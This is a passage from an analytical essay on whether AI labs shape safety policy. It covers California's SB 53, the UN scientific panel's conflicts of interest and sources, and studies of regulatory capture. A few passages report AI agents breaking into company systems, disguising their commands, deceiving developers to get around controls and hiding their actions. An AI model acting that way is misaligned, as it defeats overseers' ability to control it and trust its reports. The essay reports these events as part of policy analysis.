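| Penalty for breaking it | None | None | Fines under the AI Act for breaking the Act's duties | Up to $1 million per violation |

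Critics could reasonably describe the Californian law as rules that the labs wrote for themselves. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature described frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established voluntarily. Anthropic told the legislature that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other labs were already doing. A company can meet some of its duties by publishing the system card it would have published anyway, and a lab with a weak framework can comply by following that framework.

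Voluntary promises are easy to break when a competitor is about to release a better model. Anthropic itself warned that without a law, labs would have growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure. In 2024 Amodei had complained that some companies had no safety plan, that others had vague ones, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. SB 53 made large developers' frameworks binding, even if the frameworks themselves didn't change. It became illegal for these developers to ignore their own frameworks or make materially false statements about them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

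This change is limited because the company can rewrite its framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A lab could therefore raise its own threshold, explain that competitors had done so, and still comply with the law, though customers and journalists would be able to see the change. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for such companies. It equals 0.2 per cent of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the largest labs earn far more than that.

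The argument that company promises became law is more convincing in the EU than in California. In the EU, a regulator can see each company's whole framework, every signatory to the code of practice has to assess the same four risks, and the penalties are large enough to matter. The companies' framing still influenced the code, which keeps their basic method and lets them set their own thresholds. But people outside the companies added requirements that none of them had volunteered at the Seoul summit.

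Neither text should be judged mainly by where the idea of a framework came from. A sensible idea is no worse for coming from a nonprofit and a lab, and 120 of the labs' current and former employees wanted a stricter version than most of their employers did. The changes to the Californian bills are better evidence of industry influence. Nobody could know what voters would have approved in the case of the 2018 privacy law, but here both houses of the legislature passed a bill with audits, liability and a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, then passed one without them a year later. Newsom's veto, for which he gave his own reasons, accounts for much of the difference. However, the cuts to audits and fines in September 2025 came after his working group had reported, and the committee attributed them to opposition to the bill.

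Those late changes may already limit what labs must report. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, legislators behind three state laws called the incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Yet it is unclear whether SB 53 would require a lab to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" now require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands, but the company would be the first to judge whether that was serious enough to report to the state.

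## The UN scientific panel on AI

The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a new UN body, was also about the attack on Hugging Face. The panel exists to give every government the same assessment of the science, including those with no testing institute and no frontier lab to regulate. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, is one of the panel's two co-chairs. None of that report's writers currently work for a lab, but at least two of the panel's 40 members work for frontier labs.

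### Choosing the members

The General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the panel on 26 August 2025. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one report a year that synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report should be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies. The panel can also publish briefs on single subjects, but it must not cover military matters.

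More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in autumn 2025 to join the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the panel's *FAQ*. UNESCO, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, reviewed the candidates, according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres announced his list of 40 people on 4 February 2026. The General Assembly then appointed them for three years from 12 February, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

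Ukraine abstained from the vote. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine's representative saw a potential conflict of interest in Russia's nomination of an expert who helped manage a state-owned bank. The panel's only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank.

At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

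The table sorts the members by main employer, using the short biographies in the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*.

| Main employer | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities and academic research institutes | 26 |
| Companies | 7 |
| Public research bodies, nonprofits and news media | 5 |
| None given | 2 |

The seven companies are Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, Sberbank and two smaller firms, Multiverse Computing and CoastGIS. Google DeepMind and Meta clearly count as frontier labs. Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind. Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta, works on alignment and the democratic governance of frontier AI, which makes him the member closest to a lab safety researcher. Microsoft also trains general-purpose models, but its employee on the panel, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, runs a laboratory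 in Kenya that works with governments and nonprofits. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Lab alumni are harder to count, because the biographies are only a few sentences long and mention few past jobs. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Alibaba now makes some of China's leading models, so he might qualify. Some of the academics, including Piotr Sankowski and Vukosi Marivate, have co-founded companies. A count of employers therefore understates the panel's ties to industry, though most of these ties aren't to frontier labs.

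The best reason to include two lab employees on the panel is that they know how a lab trains and tests its models. Few of their colleagues can contradict them on that subject, so they could have disproportionate influence on technical points, even though they can't outvote the other 38 members.

### Rules the panel has and lacks

Members serve in a personal capacity and don't represent their employers or governments. They promise not to accept instructions about their panel work from anyone outside the panel. The position is unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, so a member from Meta still depends on Meta for a salary. The promise covers a manager's instructions about what to write, but it does little to keep an employee from leaving out what they already know the manager would dislike.

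The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and to keep the information up to date if appointed. No more than two members can share an employer. The resolution excludes UN employees but not employees of AI companies, whereas members of the EU's expert panel must be independent of such companies. The UN resolution does not specify who should read the disclosures, whether to publish them or when a member should stand aside.

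Guterres told the members that their independence was "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards", according to the United Nations. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Britain called trust in that independence essential to the panel's legitimacy when the General Assembly appointed the members. But the resolution's only specific safeguard for members who have a conflict is disclosure.

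A health care passage in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) illustrates why recusal matters. It describes an AI assistant that reached 93 per cent diagnostic accuracy when sorting patients, compared with 85 per cent for a "comparable foreign solution". The text doesn't name the assistant, but its source is a magazine article about a Sber Health product that runs on Sberbank's GigaChat model.

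So the panel repeated a flattering comparison involving one member's employer without naming the company. There is no evidence that Neznamov wrote or suggested the passage, and the figures may be correct. But readers cannot find out whether he took part in the discussion. The executive summary also praises AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins. This is less worrying, because the panel names the product and many outside scientists have used it.

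The resolution encourages governments, foundations and the private sector to fund the panel, as long as the contributions are public, so a lab could become a donor. The donors listed in the preliminary report are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. None of them is a lab, and the report doesn't give the amounts.

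The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, which also has staff from the ITU and UNESCO. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments were unwilling to give that office the job and wanted to draw on a wider group of agencies.

The UN says the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and three editors who helped draft the preliminary report answered to the panel on its content. Still, the report calls a UN-based platform for talks between labs, governments and scientists "one promising option", and suggests that a fund proposed by Guterres may help poorer countries. Both may be good ideas, but a UN office would also want a scientific panel to support them.

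Many of these gaps exist because governments could not agree on detailed rules. Oweke explains that they instead adopted a vague resolution, which did not set out how the panel should adopt its procedures. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must therefore write the rules and apply them, so people with possible conflicts will help decide what counts as a conflict. But the co-chairs and vice-chairs could also introduce a recusal rule or publish everyone's declarations without waiting for the General Assembly.

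### Comparisons with climate and medicine

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control. A plenary of all its member states decides the procedures, including the conflict-of-interest policy. Governments also help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A full cycle takes six or seven years, which would be too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

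Oweke describes a dispute over how far to follow this model. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the AI panel, and richer countries strongly opposed anything that might let governments influence it. Both sides broadly agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies. Oweke doubts this is possible when four members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States.

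Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden compared the panel's disclosure rules with those of older bodies. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) describe three approaches:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes individual experts' declarations in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
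- The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to follow the first approach because the panel has warned about the concentration of power in AI. The comparison with medicines is imperfect, since an expert who advises on whether to approve a drug can directly affect a company's income, while the panel only summarises research. That could justify a less public system. But even the IPCC, the least public of the three, has a committee that checks the declarations, and the UN's description of the AI panel's safeguards doesn't mention one.

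As a compromise, researchers at Oxford have proposed barring people with direct ties to industry from the main panel but allowing up to three industry-linked experts in each working group. Barral, Nickel and the other company employees would have to leave the main panel, but they could still explain to a working group how their companies build and test models.

This would protect the final decisions, but it might not reduce industry's influence on the text. If the panel had a working group for each of the seven subject areas in its preliminary report, 21 industry-linked experts could take part, three times the number of company employees now on the panel. The working groups would probably also write the first drafts, so industry's influence would depend largely on whether the main committee had the time and knowledge to challenge those drafts.

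### The preliminary report and its sources

The panel published the preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after it first met, and expects to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. Its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They postponed wider consultation with outside experts, and the report shows signs of haste. The executive summary says that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while a later section puts the figure at roughly 60 per cent, compares 2018 with 1940 and limits the claim to the United States.

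The report states that the companies being evaluated largely design the methods for evaluating safety, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that without rigorous independent assessment, assurance that a model is safe depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

The source for that conclusion is the International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites at least seven times. Bengio chaired that report and co-chairs the panel. Because the panel partly relied on the report, their agreement is not independent confirmation, though a minister who reads both documents may think it is.

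A week after publication, Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel criticised developers for assessing their own systems, but relied heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them for its claims about what AI can do. They thought the panel should have explained how it corrected for this.

The preliminary report's reference list supports them on at least one important claim. In its section on AI agents, the panel writes that "AI developers are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code". It adds that this creates a feedback loop that makes loss of control more likely and that some forecasters expect to speed up AI progress. The only source for the figure is a blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about the company's annual cloud conference. The panel turned one company's statement, made while promoting its products, into a claim about developers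 in general. Its only caveat is the word "reportedly", and the text doesn't mention Google. Other labs may well have reached similar levels, but the source can't establish that. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much faster the research goes.

The panel handled some other company figures better. In a footnote to its discussion of how many people use AI, it attributes the number for ChatGPT to OpenAI and warns that no company publishes a comparable total for the whole industry. In the section on the economy, it advises caution with headline figures because companies exaggerate what their AI can do, and the same caution would have been useful for the figure about code.

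Developers are also legitimate sources for some facts. The panel cites the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to show that labs restrict models that exceed the labs' own thresholds. A company's policy is the best evidence of its contents.

In a passage on cyberattacks, the panel cites both a developer and an outsider. It reports that advanced models found a 27-year-old flaw in one operating system and a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software, and cites Anthropic's announcement of its programme for securing software with its Mythos model. It also cites Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mozilla had access to Mythos, but it was counting bugs in its own product and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number. Its figures therefore support Anthropic's claims much better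 than another Anthropic document would have.

Tucker and colleagues also object to METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every few months. METR's dependence on the labs for access is a weakness, but its measurements aren't the same as a lab's claims about its own product. A panel that rejected both would have very little recent evidence left.

They are less convincing when they criticise the panel for emphasising frontier AI and catastrophic risk at the expense of the harms that existing systems cause. Only two of the eight main findings are mostly about the abilities of advanced AI and the difficulty of controlling it. The others cover subjects such as unequal access, neglected languages, disinformation and children's rights. However, the panel did not explain how it chose these subjects, so readers can't tell whether it included a subject because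 it is important or because a member happened to study it.

The panel had a mandate to record disagreements as well as consensus. It recorded some disagreements in published research, such as forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth that differ by a factor of ten. It did not report disagreements among its own members, beyond a notice that none of them necessarily endorses every point. Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish its methods and records of its discussions, and to present competing views where there was no consensus. They asked governments and the UN Secretariat to set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on recusal, to pool donations, and to separate the scientific work from the panel's secretariat.

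Dignum had an interest of her own, which the article discloses. She served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

The panel does not appear to have answered the critique publicly. Its *FAQ* does address whether governments can filter the findings, as they can with the IPCC's summaries, by stating that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. That statement does not answer the questions about developers' evidence, members' interests and the size of donations.

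Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, and that policies based on the report could repeat this omission. Such a definition would suit the labs, which could more easily avoid blame for systems that seem to have no maker. Elsewhere in the report, however, the panel writes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and in a passage Salvaggio himself quotes, it attributes harm mainly to choices about design and deployment.

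### The OpenAI brief and the donors

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. The panel wrote that three conditions had combined in the attack on Hugging Face: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Its immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, though it did not say by whom, and that safeguards were improving more slowly than AI's abilities. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

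The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This is broader than the definition in the International AI Safety Report, which covers only cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. A brief escape could meet the panel's definition but not the report's, so a reader comparing the two documents might think the danger had grown more than it has. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

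OpenAI would not have chosen these conclusions. But the panel has no power to demand a lab's records, and much of what outsiders know about the attack comes from OpenAI or investigators whose access OpenAI controlled. Oweke also notes that the panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The panel published this brief as an advance unedited version.

Four days later, a Byline Times investigation found that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) identified the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

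Such a tie matters more when the donor has a financial stake in the company. A donor who holds shares in Anthropic becomes richer if it does well, and a scientist who relies on that donor's grants may hesitate to say that the company's models are dangerous. A foundation that once gave OpenAI a grant may have no financial stake in it. Donors who fear a catastrophe would probably have welcomed the brief's warnings, so the concern would be that the scientists share their donors' outlook rather than that they are loyal to the company.

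The resolution's disclosure rule is broad enough to cover research grants from a lab's investors. If the panel had published its members' declarations in February, readers could have judged these ties before the brief appeared, and the panel could have defended the brief more easily.

### A commission with company leaders

The ITU helped select the panel's members and provides some of its secretariat. It also backs the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members openly include company leaders. Nobody is likely to mistake these executives' views for disinterested science. The commission is a reasonable source on what companies are willing to do, but a poor one on whether their models are safe.

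When the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) launched its preliminary report, it described its members as "independent of any government, company or institution". That is hard to take literally for the members employed by Google DeepMind and Meta. The preliminary report lists each member's country but not their employer, so readers would have to look elsewhere to learn that any of them worked for an AI lab.

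## Studies of industry influence on AI policy

People write most about striking cases of industry influence, so individual cases can't show how common it is. Several researchers have looked for wider patterns by interviewing policy experts, counting the sources that companies and others cite to regulators, or classifying news reports. None of these studies separated the lab researchers who build and test models from executives, lobbyists and the rest of the technology industry, so the results apply to those researchers only indirectly.

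### What 17 interviews found

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, and people from ten think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, four of them in Europe. They did not contact anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI.

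Each interviewee saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI. The table gives the most common answers.

| Channel | What it covers | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems, measurements and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, hearings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting researchers who then influence policymakers | 10 |
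| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers' deference to technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence on journalists and what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money and personal benefits | 4 |

Agenda-setting is much the same as framing. Some interviewees thought voluntary policies such as Anthropic's had in effect set the agenda for regulation. Others complained that companies like to argue about technical details. One compared this to disputing a military strategy using the military's own statistics, because the generals know the numbers better and can always produce more.

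In their answers about status, interviewees described executives who praised "the builders", meaning engineers who supposedly understood AI too well to fear it. In these examples, companies used technical authority to play down the risks, the opposite of the concern that lab researchers exaggerate them.

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them thought that legal barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model cost billions of dollars. Another thought that AI developers weren't yet seeking such barriers because they had not commercialised their products, a reason that no longer holds. Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy had already been captured.

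The interviews are good evidence of what informed outsiders believed in early 2024, but they can't establish how much influence companies had. Fifteen people might name agenda-setting because they had seen it happen, or because they had read the same articles about it. Showing interviewees a list probably also prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues found interviewees partly through referrals and their own searches, so the 17 interviews are not a random sample. Even with a random sample, the counts would not measure the strength of each channel. Dür's warning about asking participants who has influence also applies, because this method mainly measures reputation.

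Some of the examples are easier to check. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had gone to work for Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's Insight Forums. Those facts are public, but they don't show that the aide got Microsoft its second seat, since Schumer could have had other reasons to invite two people from one of the world's largest technology companies.

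### Companies cite less research to regulators

When a federal agency plans a rule or wants advice, it usually invites written comments. Most of these are public, so anyone can compare what companies tell the government with what others say. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a November 2026 study from the University of Washington, examined comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. The researchers started with 13,698 comments and removed very short ones, near-identical ones from mass campaigns and some other files, leaving 2,664.

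The researchers measured evidence by counting citations. A language model extracted the links, footnotes and references, and they checked its accuracy against 101 documents they had annotated by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. The table shows how often each group cited sources compared with businesses, after adjusting for comment length.

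| Commenter | All citations (businesses = 1) | Research articles (businesses = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Companies' public comments contained much less research than other people's. This is evidence against one theory of capture, at least as it applies to public comments, in which companies overwhelm officials with more technical information than anyone else can produce or check. Trade associations cited about the same amount of research as businesses but more than three times as many legal sources. The researchers suggest a division of labour in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal case.

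This result is weaker evidence about frontier labs than about business in general, because the business category includes every kind of company that commented and only a few of them are labs. The researchers also don't know what the websites in their data contain. Labs publish many system cards and technical reports on their own sites, so a lab that cited its best safety tests could appear to have cited a website and no research. A company can also put new data directly into its comment without citing anything.

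Companies were not especially likely to cite themselves either. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 56 per cent cited their own organisation at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. The 38 included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses and 9 universities. The researchers write that business commenters "most often refer to their own research", but their figures don't support this. About 16 per cent of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40 per cent for universities. Businesses did stand out for citing research of their own that had not yet been through peer review, which made up 64 per cent of their self-cited research, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

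Nobody knows whether these citations changed any decisions, partly because many of the proposals have not led to rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* mentions an earlier study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Other research has found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Businesses could therefore be cited less often than other groups and still get the rule they wanted, perhaps through meetings that leave no public record.

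### Counts of lobbyists, meetings and news reports

Industry is more dominant in counts of access than in counts of citations. Wei and colleagues report that industry hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Senior members of the European Commission held 77 per cent of their registered meetings on AI that year with industry. These figures are three years old, measure only opportunities for influence, and don't distinguish a lab from a chipmaker or a bank that uses AI.

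*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), by Rachel Leach, is a thematic analysis of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. It groups testimony by the ideas in it, which suits the study of framing better than counting witnesses would. A count by employer may also not show whether a witness from a lab has ever tested a model.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues for a June 2026 conference, lists 27 "mechanisms of capture", including lobbying, private meetings, hiring former officials and paying for research. The researchers tried to count these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 from a collection that experts had put together and 75 from Reuters coverage around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

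The study found 249 examples. The ten most common tactics included disregarding existing laws and stretching their meaning, mainly laws on competition, privacy, copyright and employment. About half the articles also contained an argument that companies or officials used to justify such behaviour. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. None of the 11 recurring arguments was about catastrophic risk.

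That counts against the theory that companies mainly use fear of disaster to get the rules they want. It is not conclusive, because Birhane and colleagues looked for arguments that justified capture, and most of those they found were for less regulation. A company that welcomed a safety rule while warning of disaster might not have appeared in their results.

The totals depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose and how they interpreted them. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Two people independently classified each of the 100 articles. At first they chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion, which may have improved the labels, but another team could well have reached different ones.

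The larger problem is the word "capture", which Carpenter and Moss would use only with evidence that industry changed a policy and harmed the public interest. Birhane and colleagues state that their results can't show whether any tactic changed a policy, and a company that lobbied and lost would still add to their count of 249.

### Metcalf's argument about safety rules

In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), Metcalf argues that safety rules for AI are particularly easy to capture. Longterm Wiki summarises the paper as a warning that powerful companies could exploit these rules for economic or political advantage, causing harm and injustice. Dickinson, citing Metcalf, writes that AI is vulnerable to capture because it changes quickly, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few firms control most of the resources.

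All three conditions exist, but they explain only why companies could influence a safety rule, not what the companies would want from it. In the classic economic account of capture, established companies seek strict rules that keep out new competitors. Companies could also use the same advantages to make the rules too weak.

There is more evidence that industry influence leads to weak rules than to rules that burden small competitors. Most of Wei's interviewees feared weak rules, and California's legislators removed compulsory audits from SB 53 and cut the maximum fine. The law also exempts smaller companies from its main duties, so it would be a poor way to burden them. According to Ball, technology companies have rarely lobbied for legal protection from competitors in recent decades, though large ones have often used existing regulation to their advantage.

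Ball also points out that AI threatens the income of many other groups, including universities, health care companies, lawyers and the media. Any of them might try to influence a regulator. They would know less than the labs about how models work, but a professional association doesn't need to understand a model's training to persuade legislators that only its members should give legal or medical advice.

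Metcalf's claim implies that safety rules are easier to capture than other rules for AI. This could be tested by comparing safety laws with copyright or privacy laws to see where companies got more of what they wanted against the public interest. The news articles that Birhane and colleagues studied contained many examples from copyright and privacy, which gives some reason to doubt that safety rules are easier to capture. But there may be many such examples because journalists write more about lawsuits than about the wording of safety tests.

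Dickinson's case for passing fewer laws about new technology makes sense if companies mostly want strict rules that hurt their competitors. If they mostly want weak rules, passing no law would give them what they want without their having to capture policymakers.

### Can safety tests delay regulation?

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety research to resist oversight. They build on Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing programs, whose designers tried to keep them outside copyright law. Yew and Judge think AI companies do something similar with data. For example, a company may train a model on artificial data and argue that privacy law doesn't apply because the data doesn't describe real people.

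They think that safety tests can influence laws that don't exist yet. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. They describe the tests as scientific and rigorous, so the promise seems reliable.
2. When legislators propose binding rules, the companies point out that the science of testing is still young and that detailed rules would be premature.
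3. Governments, universities and nonprofits then work on better tests, sometimes with the companies' money. This makes the voluntary system more credible without making it compulsory.

Yew and Judge compare companies that adopt mild rules of their own, leaving less room for strict ones, to firefighters who burn a strip of land so that a larger fire can't cross it. In 2023 OpenAI told the American government that methods for testing risks were "nascent" and that it should help improve them. In his 2024 letter about SB 1047, Amodei called the same immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

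The companies' two claims about testing don't necessarily contradict each other. A test can be good enough to give a useful warning but too crude to write into law. The International AI Safety Report also found that the tests are immature.

The immaturity of safety tests doesn't imply that governments should wait. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, that is at least as good a reason to slow its development as to delay regulation. Anthropic has drawn both conclusions, asking for compulsory tests in 2023 and calling even modest outside checks premature in 2025. The company may have had good reasons for the change, but the tests' immaturity can't be one of them, because it was already known in 2023.

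Later events only partly fit the theory. Voluntary frameworks did not stop legislation in California or the EU, where they became the basis for binding rules. They may have made the legislation milder, especially in California, but without them there might have been no law at all.

Yew and Judge accept that the methods they criticise may still protect people. They support their argument with well-chosen quotations, but they don't count how often companies cited the immaturity of tests as a reason for delay, or how often companies asked for compulsory tests instead. A critic could test their theory by asking a company in advance how good the tests would have to be before it accepted a legal requirement. If the company then kept raising that standard, it would look much more like the companies Yew and Judge describe.

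Deepak P. (2024) argues in *AI Safety* that governments and corporations dominate the discussion of AI safety, and that the word "safe" can make exploitative systems seem acceptable. A model might pass every test of whether it helps people build weapons and still sort job applications unfairly. This is a good argument against treating a system card as a complete assessment, but it doesn't show that the card's tests are unnecessary.

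### When labs disagree or lose

The labs have often disagreed with one another, and governments have often rejected their advice. The labs split over SB 1047, and some of their employees backed the bill against their employers' wishes. Congress never created the licensing agency that Sam Altman had asked for, and the president let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China against Anthropic's advice.

The US government has even tried to punish a lab. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The dispute was over how the military could use Anthropic's models, not over safety regulation, but the fact that Anthropic had to go to court makes it hard to believe that the company controls the government.

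These cases are strong evidence against the idea that the labs act together and usually get what they want, but weaker evidence against industry influence in general. A government that rejected Anthropic's advice about chips because it preferred Nvidia's would still be influenced by an AI company. A lab can also lose on one policy and still supply much of what legislators hear about AI, as Anthropic did.

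The real disagreements may also be smaller than the public ones. Wei and colleagues cite press reports that companies that publicly support regulation are often much less supportive in private. One of their interviewees suspected that some large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, so that they would have little to change while their competitors had to catch up.

Critics weaken their case when they treat every outcome as proof of industry power. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that the American government had been persuaded to regulate AI "in lockstep with" industry-centred expertise. It also notes that much of the industry fought SB 1047, which was quite a narrow bill. Both statements may be true, but if cooperation and opposition both count as evidence of capture, nothing a company does could count as evidence against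 it.

### Where the fear of catastrophe came from

A government body that agrees with the labs may not have got the idea from them. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, an influential book about the danger of losing control of AI. Sam Altman borrowed from Bostrom, recommending the book on his blog early the next year, months before he co-founded OpenAI.

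The more specific ideas are newer and have more mixed origins. For example, the policy of tying safeguards to test results came largely from a nonprofit, but Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, had worked at OpenAI and later joined the US government. It would make little sense to divide his ideas into those from the labs and those from elsewhere.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in an old story about laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol when the shops were closed. In R Street's theory, safety advocates likewise make sincere arguments for rules that may benefit someone else.

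The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory also requires bootleggers, who support a regulation because they stand to profit from it. It would fit a safety law that protected the largest labs from competition and that those labs had supported. It fits SB 1047 badly, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to the bill while many safety advocates wanted it.

Politicians may also have listened to voters. The R Street Institute itself cites a Pew poll in which 57 per cent of Americans thought that AI posed high risks to society and only 25 per cent thought its benefits were high. Those voters were not necessarily worried about extinction or biological weapons, but their concern gave senators a reason to act on AI that did not depend on Anthropic or any donor.

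### Fellowships that donors and companies paid for

Donor influence became a public controversy in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, placed the fellows. Critics worried that the fellows would direct Congress towards distant catastrophes and licensing rules that might help the largest labs.

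Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had also invested early in Anthropic. But the fellows did not work for a lab, and a shared concern about catastrophe would explain the funding at least as well as a wish to raise the value of Anthropic's shares.

Wei and colleagues cite another 2023 Politico article, which reported that technology companies including Google and Microsoft also funded fellows who worked as congressional staff. One of their interviewees thought that technical experts sometimes made an office less likely to support the most extreme kinds of regulation. Critics of Horizon, by contrast, worried that its fellows would make Congress too eager to regulate.

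Both effects could be real, and either could be an improvement. A fellow who can read a system card might talk a senator out of an unworkable rule, or point out that a company has not tested for an obvious danger. Congress has few people who can do this, partly because it doesn't pay for enough of them. The simplest solution would be for Congress to fund the positions itself, though it might hire many of the same people.

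Researchers who study industry influence also have funders. RAND, the think tank where Wei and colleagues did their study, has received grants from Open Philanthropy. Birhane's laboratory has support from foundations concerned about the power of technology companies. This funding doesn't make the research wrong, but a critic who dismisses one side's work because its donors share its outlook would have to dismiss the other side's too.

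### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

Suppose a government decides that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, and requires labs to test for this. The labs may have persuaded it, or the wider community of academics, nonprofits and donors who worry about catastrophe may have. Or the officials may have looked at good evidence and reached the right conclusion. The decision alone can't show which explanation is correct, because all three predict it, but they differ in what else they predict.

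| What to look at | If the labs had the most influence | If the wider community did | If officials followed the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
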